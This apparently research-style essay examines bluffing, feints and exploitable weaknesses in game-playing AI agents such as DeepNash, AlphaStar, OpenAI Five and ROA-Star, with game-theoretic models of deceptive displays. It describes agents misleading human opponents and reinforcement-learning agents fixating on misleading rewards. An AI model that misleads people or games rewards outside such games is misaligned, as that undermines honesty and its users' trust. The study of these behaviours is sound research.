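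In one match, DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with an unidentified Scout, which ranks only 2, as a player holding the 10 might do. The human led the Scout towards their Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues call this a positive bluff, because the piece seemed stronger than it was. In a negative bluff, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. The four soldiers on the ramp in StarCraft are a positive bluff. A negative bluff there would be to make a strong force look like a routine patrol so that the enemy attacks it.

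Perolat and colleagues note that a human observer would naturally describe these moves as "bluffing", though they did not program DeepNash to deceive or to explicitly estimate what the opponent believed. They trained it towards a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In a game with hidden information, such an equilibrium usually requires some randomness. For example, DeepNash usually protects its Flag, the piece it must not lose, with Bombs, but occasionally does not, so that an opponent cannot rely on the pattern. These matches show an agent misleading people, but they do not test how well it resists being misled.

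### Rewards that mislead

Some researchers use "deception" for a problem that involves no trick by an opponent. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018, a different team from the one that built the four-quadrant game) presents small arcade games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. In one, the player can kill three hostages for two points each or rescue them for one point each. Rescuing all three lets the player defeat an enemy worth 14 points, while killing them leads to defeat. In tests of 36 game-playing programs, run ten times each, only 14 of the 360 runs found the better strategy. No program did well at every game.

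Most of those programs planned by simulating future moves. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested a deep reinforcement learning method called A2C on four of the games. In one game, flowers grow from a value of zero to ten points if the player leaves them alone. A2C's score rose at first, then fell as it learned to collect the flowers before they had time to grow. It averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for a simple planning program. In another game, the agent could give a banker three points and receive five a little later. It learned to hand over the points, run to a far corner and wait there for the return. Going to the corner had no effect on the return, but the walk took about as long as the delay. Across the four games, A2C found the best strategy on only one level.

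These failures have a different cause from a feint. Damien Anderson and colleagues excluded hidden and false information from their games, and they note that a player with unlimited computing power could not be deceived in them because it could examine every possible future. A StarCraft player with the same power still would not know which base holds an army in the fog. Better training may also permanently fix the flower problem, whereas an opponent can change a feint once the agent has learned to resist it. The two problems can combine, for example if a player baits an agent with easy points that it learned to overvalue in training.

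### Two bases and one army

A small game shows what it means to be fooled. The defender has two bases and one army, which is equally likely to be at either base. The attacker gets 10 points for attacking the empty base and loses 6 for attacking the defended one. Before the attack, the defender makes one base look strong and the other weak. The display is honest if the defended base looks strong, and false if the defender puts decoys at the empty base and hides the army at the other.

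| | Honest display | False display |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the weak-looking base | +10 | −6 |
| Attack the strong-looking base | −6 | +10 |

Suppose that in training the strong-looking base held the army 90% of the time. Attacking the weak-looking base was then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4

and attacking the strong-looking one was worth −4.4. Training on wins and losses will teach the agent to attack weak-looking bases, and against those opponents this is the best policy. Then it meets someone who always puts decoys at the empty base. The agent follows the same policy and loses 6 points every time.

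An attacker who ignores the display and picks a base by coin toss averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, whatever the defender does. The defender can hold any attacker to an average of 2 by tossing a coin to decide which base looks strong, because the display then gives no information about which base is strong. So when displays carry no penalty, the value of the game, meaning the average result when both sides play as well as possible, is 2.

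The same reasoning gives a price for trusting a display. The attacker may be more likely to attack the left base under one display than under the other. Call the higher probability h and the lower one l. A defender who knows them will use the display that produces h when the army is on the left, and the one that produces l when it is on the right. The attacker's average result is then

½(10 − 16h) + ½(16l − 6) = 2 − 8(h − l)

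An agent that always believes the display has h = 1 and l = 0, which gives −6. One that attacks the weak-looking base 73% of the time and the strong-looking one 27% of the time gets about −1.7. Only an agent with h = l can guarantee 2, so optimal play ignores free displays. A researcher could also measure h − l in a real agent by changing only the display.

The coin-tosser is safer, but it earns only 2 against the honest opponents from training, while the trusting agent earns 8.4. The coin-tosser also still attacks the defended base in half of all games, so a recording of an agent marching into an army is not enough to show that the agent played badly.

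Other models give similar results for the defender. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) describes one by Powell in which the defender knows how vulnerable each target is and the attacker does not. At equilibrium, the defender allocates resources the same way however vulnerable the targets are, so the attacker learns nothing from the defences.

### When displays cost something

Nearly all displays in StarCraft use up or tie up resources. Gun towers cost minerals, and soldiers guarding an empty base cannot fight elsewhere. Suppose the defender loses c points by making a false display and none by making an honest one. If attackers ignored displays, defenders would have no reason to make false ones, so every display would be honest and attackers would be foolish to ignore them. At equilibrium, the attacker chooses the weak-looking base with probability ½ + c/32, which is 62.5% when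 c is 4. This makes lying and honesty equally good for the defender, who still lies half the time. If c is above 16, the most a lie can gain, the defender never lies.

A small cost that every defender can afford therefore affects what the attacker should do without making the display more reliable. The display is informative if enough defenders cannot afford to fake it. If false displays are too expensive in 70% of games, a weak-looking base is empty at least 70% of the time, even if every defender who can afford a false display uses one. Attacking the base is then worth at least 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2.

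Deception may still be worthwhile for a defender when it takes resources away from the real asset. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender divides resources between a real asset and a decoy, and the attacker does not know which is which. In a worked example, the defender puts resources on the decoy with probability 0.29 when the attacker reaches a fork. This leaves the attacker with beliefs of 53% and 47% about which target is real, and no reason to prefer either direction. The paper calls this "purposeful deception" because it follows from the defender's best strategy, with no separate reward for deceiving.

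### Telling a mistake from bad luck

A decision is a mistake if another available option had a higher expected value given everything the agent had observed by then, regardless of how the game turned out.

To apply this test to a match, a researcher would stop the game at the moment of choice and create many versions of it. Each would match what the agent had observed but differ in what was hidden, such as the position of the enemy army. The hidden details would have to vary in the same proportions as in games against the opponents of interest. The researcher would then play out an attack on each plausible target from every version and average the results for each target. If another target did clearly better, the agent's choice was a mistake. If none did, and the attack ran into an army, the agent was unlucky. Agents like AlphaStar choose actions at random according to probabilities they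 assign, so the researcher should also check how likely the agent was to choose that attack. A bad attack is weaker evidence of a misjudgement if the agent gave it a 2% chance than if it gave it 90%.

Whether being fooled is a mistake depends on which opponents the researcher assumes. In the two-base game, attacking the weak-looking base is right against the training opponents, and the one attack in ten that fails is bad luck. Against an opponent who always lies, the same attack on the same evidence is wrong every time. An agent meeting this opponent for the first time cannot know that, so its first decision is reasonable even though its policy is exploitable.

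Repeated deception can change the best choice. Suppose 5% of opponents always lie and the rest are honest 90% of the time. After one deception, the chance that this opponent is a liar rises from 5% to about 34%. The weak-looking base still has a 59% chance of being empty, so attacking it remains the better choice. After a second deception, the chance of a liar is about 84% and the weak-looking base is empty only 14% of the time, so attacking it a third time is a mistake.

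An agent can learn from earlier deceptions only if it remembers them. If its network is no longer being updated and its memory covers only the current match, an opponent can use the same trick again in the next one. Repeated errors within a match are harder to justify, because the agent can use what it remembers. Bringing its whole army home for a small raid may be sensible the first time, but doing so for the fifth identical raid is probably a mistake if no larger force has ever followed the raiders.

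## Recorded matches in which agents misread a threat

In a StarCraft II game on January 24, 2019, which it lost to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, AlphaStar repeatedly brought its whole army home to respond to a small raid. This is the best-known example of an agent behaving this way. DeepMind broadcast the game live and later released the replay, so anyone can check the moves, but people still disagree about why AlphaStar made them.

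### The live game against MaNa

AlphaStar had won its first ten games against professionals, and DeepMind kept those games secret until the day of the broadcast. On December 12, 2018, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO played Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could then play, although he normally plays another. A week later AlphaStar beat MaNa, a Protoss specialist, by the same score. The live game was a rematch against MaNa on the same map.

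Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts a different agent in each of the 11 games. The agent in the last game, against MaNa, differed most from the others. It could see and act only within its camera's frame, while the first ten had no camera to manage. DeepMind called it a prototype with just seven days of training, which by Korzekwa's estimate was half as much as the agents that had beaten MaNa in December.

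The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* gives the fullest account of the game. AlphaStar quickly got ahead and sent a large army, mostly Stalkers (basic walking units that shoot from a distance), towards MaNa's base. MaNa then flew two units in a transport aircraft into the middle of AlphaStar's base. Other viewers identified them as Immortals, heavy walkers that are particularly good at killing Stalkers. They could do some damage but not destroy the base by themselves.

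AlphaStar sent its entire army home. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa loaded the two units into the transport and flew them away. The army set off again, the transport came back, and the army turned around again. This went on until MaNa had built a force strong enough to win a direct fight.

MaNa also had an Observer, an invisible scouting unit, watching AlphaStar's army, which probably helped with the timing. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) quotes the commentator Artosis saying during the game that MaNa could gain an advantage by continuing to "lure AlphaStar back", so the idea of a lure is not just hindsight. The article also describes MaNa harassing AlphaStar with Stalkers, which conflicts with the other accounts. That description may come from a remark by Artosis about Stalkers "coming back and forth", which fits AlphaStar's army better.

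One viewer pointed out that AlphaStar followed the transport with three Oracles, flying units that can attack only ground targets. A single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft available to the same race, could have shot the transport down, but AlphaStar never built one. When MaNa finally attacked, the commentators wondered where AlphaStar's army was. gwern, a pseudonymous writer posting notes on the broadcast, thought a whole group of AlphaStar's units went past MaNa's units without doing anything.

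### Whether the raids decided the game

The Escapist attributes AlphaStar's loss to the raids. In its view, AlphaStar could have ignored the two units, accepted the damage and destroyed MaNa's base. Synced adds that the raids slowed AlphaStar's economy, although one viewer counted three bases for AlphaStar and two for MaNa shortly before the final attack.

In the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration…* (2019), a poster reports that MaNa said in a video that the Immortal drop did not win the game. Answering questions the day after the broadcast, MaNa described a different weakness. He said AlphaStar focused so heavily on winning with basic units that it built almost nothing else, which didn't work this time.

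Both explanations can be true. The retreats gave MaNa several minutes, which he used to build Immortals and buy weapon upgrades. In that time, AlphaStar added little but more basic units. If AlphaStar's army had been better equipped, it might have survived the final attack despite marching back and forth.

MaNa's raids with two Immortals were a diversion. If The Escapist is right that AlphaStar could have ignored them and won, they were closer to a feint, because they were worthwhile only if AlphaStar's army turned back. But they involved very little deception, since the Immortals were real and were attacking AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's clearest error was sending too much of its army to deal with them.

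### Why the army kept turning back

The Escapist argues that AlphaStar could not spot a pattern and adapt to it. A human, it says, would have left a few units at home, built some fixed defences or a fighter or two, or carried on with the attack. It doubts that the new camera was to blame. A viewer put a similar argument to the developers. The whole army went back and forth as the transport slipped in and out of the fog of war, which seemed to the viewer to be a failure of understanding rather than a problem with the controls.

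AlphaStar may instead have judged the raid correctly but had no good way to respond. Leaving ten Stalkers at home while thirty attack means giving orders in two places at once, and The Escapist notes that AlphaStar tended to move its units as a single group. Korzekwa also thought that this agent was less willing to split its forces than the earlier ones, and suspected that the camera was the reason, because the agent could no longer see everything at once and had to remember what was happening elsewhere.

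The December games give mixed support to the idea that the camera caused the agents to overreact. In the fourth game against MaNa, an agent without the camera attacked with Stalkers from three directions at once, so at least one earlier agent could divide an army very well. But TLO, who had faced only agents that could see the whole map, said after the broadcast that the agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a little harassment and were worse at multitasking than expected. If that description is accurate, the camera may have made the overreaction worse but did not create it.

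The other main cause Korzekwa suspects is the short training. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the one MaNa beat, and in DeepMind's internal games they lost 94% of the time to the agents that beat MaNa in December. But DeepMind's own ratings weaken this explanation. After seven days, DeepMind rated the camera version above 7,000 points on its internal scale, almost level with a comparison agent that could see the whole map, and it rated both above MaNa. However, these ratings came from games against other agents. If none of those agents kept flying two units in and out of a base, a high rating would be little evidence of how AlphaStar would respond to that tactic.

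This is why Korzekwa does not rule out a third explanation, that AlphaStar had such flaws all along and MaNa needed only a few games to find one. Korzekwa points out that professional players do not win tournament matches by getting their opponent to make the same obvious mistake over and over. David Silver, who co-led the AlphaStar project, agreed that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness but said it was hard to know whether the cause was the camera, the shorter training, the different training opponents or something else.

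Nobody has shown that AlphaStar was deceived in the sense of expecting a bigger attack than the one it faced. One check would be to look at its running estimate of its chances while the transport was overhead. A viewer asked to see this for the lost game, and Oriol Vinyals, the other project lead, replied that the team had not looked at it yet. A sharp drop whenever the Immortals landed would suggest that AlphaStar overrated the threat. If the estimate hardly moved, the trouble was more likely in how it controlled its army. (Researchers have since examined what agents' internal states hold about coming attacks, but in other games.)

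Whatever the cause, the later retreats are harder to justify than the first. The army had arrived too late to catch the raiders each time, and staying at home or continuing the attack were obvious alternatives.

### Misjudgements in games AlphaStar won

AlphaStar may have misjudged threats in the December games too, but these cases received less attention because it won every game. One viewer described AlphaStar's Phoenixes, which can lift ground units into the air, repeatedly picking up a Stalker at the front of MaNa's advancing army and dropping it when the rest of the army came into view. This wasted the energy the ability uses. The viewer wondered whether AlphaStar forgot the army each time it went out of sight. However, AlphaStar has a memory, and the same moves could have come from a bad habit in using Phoenixes.

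Posters in the forum thread also say that AlphaStar attacked one of its own buildings and showed no understanding of force fields, temporary barriers that can cut an army in two. In the fourth game against MaNa, it jumped its Stalkers forward and lost about seven of them in exchange for one Immortal. TLO also thought the agents were weak against force fields and were not careful enough at ramps and narrow passages.

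AlphaStar often succeeded with attacks that looked reckless. It went up ramps into defended positions that most professionals would have avoided, and MaNa said it played without fear. Some posters concluded that it could predict the result of a battle almost perfectly. Another objected that AlphaStar might be predicting battles against an opponent who controlled units as well as it did, since it had practiced against other agents. If so, it could misjudge a defended base and still take it, because MaNa could not control the defenders as well as another agent would have.

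Korzekwa's measurements support part of that objection. In every December win against MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one five-second burst of nearly 500 actions per minute or more, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa found no clear case of a human reaching that speed in combat in 15 games between professionals, and one winner peaked at 215 in combat. DeepMind had attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, but later added a note that its effective bursts were sometimes faster than either player's. MaNa blamed his losses on AlphaStar's control of its units. The wins are therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar was good at judging defences.

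MaNa also misread threats. In December, MaNa saw AlphaStar put up many of the buildings that produce basic soldiers, with little sign of investment in anything more advanced. A human opponent who does this is usually preparing an all-out attack, so MaNa defended too heavily and neglected the economy. AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept its own economy going. MaNa's reading was sensible against the opponents MaNa was used to. AlphaStar's retreats may also have come from expectations formed against familiar opponents, but MaNa, unlike AlphaStar, noticed the problem and changed approach for the next game.

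### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder against players who had agreed to take part. The best clue that a player had met AlphaStar was that it didn't use control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting sets of units. As far as Korzekwa knew, every strong human uses them. The Dutch player and commentator Lowko grew suspicious when an opponent that had clearly lost lifted its buildings into the air and flew workers into his base to fight. Lowko won and found more odd behaviour in the replay.

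Korzekwa reviewed some of the replays that players had posted. The suspected agents trapped themselves inside their own base with structures they had built, kept using tactics that were not working, and crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a cleverly placed enemy unit. The last error is the closest in these games to falling for bait, because a visible target drew an army into a bad position. It is also a simpler case than MaNa's raids, since the agent only had to weigh one enemy unit against the danger of the ground in front of it. Korzekwa thought all these flaws resembled the one MaNa had exploited.

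Other observers complained that the ladder agents rarely scouted and did not adapt to what they found. Some said the same of the agents in the January broadcast, and one poster in the forum thread described a "complete lack of scouting". An agent that rarely scouts is vulnerable to concealment, although a feint it never sees cannot draw it away. Silver disputed part of this, saying that many agents in the league reacted strongly to their opponents and changed the units they built according to what they observed. Silver was speaking in January about agents that mostly never played in public, so both descriptions could be accurate.

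AlphaStar won often despite these mistakes. Korzekwa estimated that the suspected accounts won about 90–95% of their games early on and later a majority against Grandmasters, the top 200 players in each region. Vinyals and colleagues reported that the final agents finished above 99.8% of ranked players. Poor scouting can do little harm against ladder opponents, who mostly play standard strategies and did not know they were facing AlphaStar. AlphaStar could therefore have ranked just as high even if it would still have pulled its whole army home in response to a fifth identical raid.

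The posted replays also make AlphaStar's play look odder than it was. Players often suspected they had faced AlphaStar because their opponent did something strange, and they were more likely to share a strange game than a routine defeat. Searching for the missing control groups gives a fairer sample, because it also finds AlphaStar games in which nothing odd happened. But Korzekwa did not count how many of those games contained each error, and some of the games may have been played by weaker versions than the final agents.

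### Human wins in Dota 2

The public played far more games against agents in Dota 2, but the records contain less detail about how people won. In August 2017, an OpenAI bot beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in a version of the game with one hero on each side. OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and reported that they played more than 1,000 games.

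One successful method used creeps, the soldiers controlled by the game. The human player went behind the bot's front towers, got the bot's newly arrived creeps to chase them, and led the creeps around the map. By repeating this with each new wave, the player could draw dozens of creeps away. Without their protection, the bot's tower eventually fell, and in this version losing a tower meant losing the game.

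The human misdirected the creeps, which follow fixed rules, rather than the bot. The bot was vulnerable because it had no good response to a situation it had presumably never met in practice. These wins are therefore a poor example of a learned agent falling for a feint, even though luring was central to them. The other successful methods OpenAI listed did not depend on misdirection. They were early kills, which players achieved with an unusual purchase that made their hero faster or with very accurate use of its attacks.

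OpenAI's later agents, which controlled all five heroes on a team, lost to human teams at the 2018 world championship in Vancouver. Gwern thought they played badly in slow, defensive games or whenever they were behind. Opponents could exploit these weaknesses without deception.

The 2019 version of OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 public games, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues do not sort these losses by tactic, so the number that involved misdirection is unknown. Each of the 29 teams won at least once, so no team can have used a trick to win more than 14 times. A team with 14 wins would be worth studying, but if each team won only once or twice, they might simply have played well on the day.

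### More recent agents

No comparable account of a raid or feint appears to exist for the agents of 2025 and 2026. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues is the most promising source, because feints matter in that game and the two best human players together beat the agent 85 times. Someone could check where the agent's main army was when the decisive attack began in each of those games. The players' 221 losses would matter just as much, because they presumably tried feints in those games too. If they feinted equally often in wins and losses, the feints probably did not explain the wins.

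### What it would take to test the MaNa game

MaNa's raids form the clearest sequence on record, but they all come from one game. They are not independent trials, because each retreat left AlphaStar in a similar position, with the same opponent and much the same memory of the game. AlphaStar also chooses its actions partly at random, so it might have continued its attack in a replay of the same game. One viewer asked the developers how often the agent would win if it and MaNa replayed the game many times from the point where AlphaStar was ahead.

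Nobody appears to have run a proper test. Researchers would start from the moment before the first raid and run the agent many times with the two Immortals, with a harmless unit in their place, and with no raid. In each run, they would record what share of the army returned to base. Repeating the test with one of the December agents would help show how much the camera mattered, and giving professionals the same position would show how large a response is normal. Researchers could reconstruct the position from the replay, which contains both players' commands. They would also need the trained agent, but DeepMind released only the replays.

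## Why self-play leaves agents open to tactics they have not met

AlphaStar may have kept calling its army home from MaNa's raids because none of its training opponents had raided in that way. The general argument has four steps:

1. An agent learns good responses to the opponents it meets in training.
2. In self-play, those opponents come to resemble the agent itself.
3. If none of them uses a certain deception, the agent loses nothing by being vulnerable to it, so training does not correct the weakness.
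4. The agent's response to that deception is therefore untrained and may be badly wrong.

### Objections to the argument

Agents can use general skills to do well against opponents they have never met. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) gives an example from a card game with hidden hands, usually for four players. Agents that practised only against a fixed program called Smart won 29.9% of their games against it, while agents that used the same learning method but practised only against themselves won 32.5%. Similarly, a StarCraft agent that has learned to send just enough defenders against ordinary attacks might also handle a feint sensibly.

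*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overfitting to a single opponent as a well-known problem of self-play, but developers can vary the opponents so that they are not all near-copies of the agent. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, which must have included many feints. However, imitation teaches an agent to respond as those players did, and they presumably fell for some of the feints.

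The most serious objection is that large-scale self-play should discover any deception that helps an agent win. If an agent sends its whole army home to deal with two raiders, a copy that happens to try such a raid will win more often. Training will then make the raid more common until the agent learns to counter it. Self-play sometimes works this way. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which both sides developed a succession of new strategies. DeepNash, the Stratego agent, learned to bluff through self-play alone.

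An agent has to try a deception by chance before training can reward it. A feint may work only if a squad approaches one base, the enemy army follows it, and the main army attacks another base before the enemy can return. An agent that tries only the first part divides its army and gains nothing, so training discourages it. If each of the three parts occurred independently in one game in 1,000, all three would occur together in one game in a billion. Vinyals and colleagues describe a similar problem with aircraft. An agent that is good with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft because it uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to discover good aircraft play by chance.

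Random variation in self-play produces some deceptions much more readily than others. A bluff in Stratego uses ordinary moves with a different piece, so it comes up often. MaNa's raid needed only a transport and two Immortals, and longer training might well have produced it. A feint that needs two armies to act at the right times is harder to find.

An agent may happen to respond well to a deception that nobody used in training, because the network treats a new situation much like the familiar ones it most resembles. The argument is therefore a reason to expect weaknesses, but it can't be used to predict which tactics will expose them.

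### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much an agent could lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the agent's policy, and u(σ, π) is the average result for an opponent using policy σ against it. The maximum is over every possible opponent policy, and v is what the opponent would average if both sides played optimally. In the game with two bases and one army, the agent could have guaranteed an average of 2, but it always believed the display and averaged −6 against the best deceiver, so its exploitability was 8.

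An agent that beats every past version of itself can still be exploited, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If the first agent always plays rock, its successor learns to always play paper and wins every game. An opponent who plays scissors would still beat this successor every time.

| Agent's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
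| Paper ⅔ of the time, scissors ⅓ | +⅓ | +⅓ | −⅔ | ⅔ |
| Each ⅓ of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the second row beats the rock player and the paper player on average, so it would beat every past version if those were the only two. But its exploitability is still ⅔. It has a reason to play all three moves equally only once a scissors player joins the training. An undiscovered feint is like the missing scissors player, because the agent's training results contain no sign of the weakness.

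An agent that trains only against its latest copy may also cycle through strategies, as if going from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind calls the underlying problem forgetting, since each new version can lose the ability to beat an older one. Fictitious self-play addresses this by having the agent play against a mixture of all its predecessors. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain in *TLeague* that this draws the agent towards a Nash equilibrium, where its exploitability would be zero in a game of this kind.

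That result assumes that the learner finds the best response to each mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, it can try all three moves. In StarCraft, it has to search using reinforcement learning and may never try the plan that is the best response. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exploitability in StarCraft exactly. Researchers can train an opponent against the agent or take its worst result against a collection of players, but both methods may miss a stronger opponent.

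### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft II agents. It compares its solution, a league of agents, to practising with friends who try to expose a player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. DeepMind trained 12 agents in the league at once. Each of the three races had one main agent meant to play well against everyone, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind periodically added frozen copies of all 12 agents to the league.

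A main exploiter trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. If its chance of winning was below 20%, it spent half its games on earlier, easier versions of them. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained only to imitate humans. League exploiters played every past player to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. Each time the league saved a copy of a league exploiter, that exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset.

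The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat. When choosing among past players, the program favoured difficult ones by giving each opponent B the weight

w(B) = (1 − P[agent beats B])^p

where p controls how strongly it favours them. With p set to 2 for illustration, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues chose this approach because a successful trick is rare. An agent that played hundreds of opponents equally often could ignore the one with the trick and still have a good average.

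The weighting also affects how long an agent stays resistant to a deception. An agent that beats a feinting opponent 95% of the time will meet it about one-hundredth as often as it meets an evenly matched opponent. It may then forget how to resist the feint, but if it does, its win rate against that opponent will fall and the program will pair them more often again. This works only if a player in the league has already discovered the feint.

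Human games helped to keep unusual strategies in the league. The program summarized the strategy in each recording as the first 20 buildings and units, plus a record of what the player made over the whole game. Main agents often received one of these summaries and a reward for following it. The summaries did not include where the player sent their army, so they could preserve an unusual choice of units but not a feint with standard units.

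During training, AlphaStar's value function receives information about both sides, so its estimate can drop as soon as an army turns back needlessly in response to a feint. The policy does not receive this information, and the drop helps it only if some opponents in the league use feints.

### What the exploiters contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss on both sides. They rated the main agents' strength on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0. They measured exploitability with relative population performance, the expected result when the best mixture of players from one league meets the best mixture from another.

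| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three under the paper's rating formula. The change in the last column suggests that exploiters also made the whole league much harder to exploit.

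A separate comparison shows that agents can forget earlier skills and still have a high rating. Agents trained only against current versions reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of agents that also played past versions. But their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that had also played past versions.

Other results also suggest that self-play does not quickly discover everything useful. Without any human data, the AlphaStar agent reached a rating of only 149, far below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. With full use of human data, it reached 1,540. These runs lasted about a twentieth as many steps as AlphaStar's full training, so self-play might have discovered more with time, but at that point it had not learned skills much simpler than feinting.

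Agents trained by self-play may also learn less strategy when they can improve faster in another way. Doubling the number of actions AlphaStar could take lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent focused more on refining its control of units and less on learning varied strategies. A member of the team told Rock Paper Shotgun that strategies became more diverse soon after the team limited the action rate. Before that, agents often favoured one unit and won with a single perfectly executed attack. An agent that can win this way gains little from learning feints, so its copies get little practice against them.

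The team also tested the main agents against 17 strategies that it had kept out of the league, such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the enemy's base early in the game. The main agents beat a growing share of these strategies as training went on, while the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' decline could also mean that they had become worse at finding the weaknesses that remained.

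### ROA-Star

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league and trained it for ten days. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the rest of the league. Huang and colleagues suggest that as the main agent improves, an exploiter that starts by imitating humans and explores freely becomes less likely to find a winning strategy. Their league used less computing power than the original, so the result does not prove that DeepMind's exploiters failed for the same reason.

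In replays of AlphaStar's ladder games, Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, and it rarely scouted effectively. DeepMind gave the cannon rush as an example of a strategy it kept out of the league for testing. AlphaStar did well in those tests but was evidently still vulnerable to humans who used the strategy.

Agents do not always carry out the strategy they are given, which could help explain the difference. Huang and colleagues told exploiters to follow six unusual sequences of buildings and units. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters completed none of them. The team then changed the reward so that an exploiter earned points for each correct item only until its first mistake, and added a training term that pushed it towards the item it had missed. Once these exploiters had made all the other items in a sequence, they produced the last one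 50–80% of the time. A league can therefore assign a strategy for months without its agents ever facing an opponent that plays it competently.

ROA-Star, the team's new system, replaces most of AlphaStar's exploiters with ones that pursue a particular strategy, drawn from a set of 193 that the team extracted from human games. When the league resets an exploiter, the exploiter has a 50% chance of receiving a strategy the main agent carries out poorly. It then starts from the human-imitating network and looks for an unfamiliar plan that works. It has a 30% chance of starting as a copy of the main agent and refining one of that agent's most successful strategies. In the remaining 20% of cases, it explores freely, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

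ROA-Star also contains a network that estimates what the fog hides. Huang and colleagues trained it on human games to predict how many units and buildings of each type the opponent has, what they are researching, and whether key buildings stand outside their base. The agent receives a summary of the opponent's strategy from this network and earns a reward when new information improves the predictions:

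r = max(H(t) − min H(t′), 0)

H is the prediction error, and t′ runs over the 30 seconds after time t. The reward encourages scouting and does not penalize the agent if the predictions get worse as the game becomes more complicated.

The team trained ROA-Star's main agent and the rebuilt AlphaStar agent for ten days, then tested both against every player from both leagues. The AlphaStar agent won 70.2% of games on average but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its most difficult opponent. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star because the test included the exploiters it had trained with. Even so, the AlphaStar agent's results show that an agent can have a good average and still lose almost every game to one opponent.

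Opponent modelling also helped on its own. Adding it to the AlphaStar agent raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent that specialised in Stalkers, and by between 6 and 10 percentage points against three other specialised opponents.

Huang and colleagues then had three professionals play 20 games each against the version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days. The players could watch replays between games and had a week between their two sessions, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it, and Jieshi and MacSed must have won more than half of their later games to draw level. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently. That may be true over 20 games, but the falling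 win rate suggests that the agent could have done worse in a longer series.

These results do not show whether ROA-Star resists feints. Its opponent model predicts what the enemy has, not where its army will attack, so it is better suited to countering concealment than feints. Reacting to scouting information can also create a new weakness. For example, a StarCraft player can start a building, let a scout see it, then cancel it and get most of the resources back. This trick is more likely to mislead an agent that changes its army in response to what it scouts than one that does not scout.

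### The claim that AlphaStar feinted

In *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) list AlphaStar as having learned to feint. They say its game data show it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there, and that this helped it defeat 99.8% of active human players.

The survey's only source for the feints is Kelsey Piper's Vox article *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), which covers the January 2019 demonstration. The 99.8% figure refers to different agents, which played on the public ladder later that year after a new round of training. It is the share of players they ranked above, not the share they defeated. Scientific American reports that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. Even if the January agents feinted, this would not show that the later agents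 did or that feints helped them win.

Park and colleagues do not identify a specific game or moment in a replay, and Vinyals and colleagues do not mention feints. DeepMind released replays from the January demonstration and the ladder, but nobody appears to have published an analysis that identifies a feint in either set.

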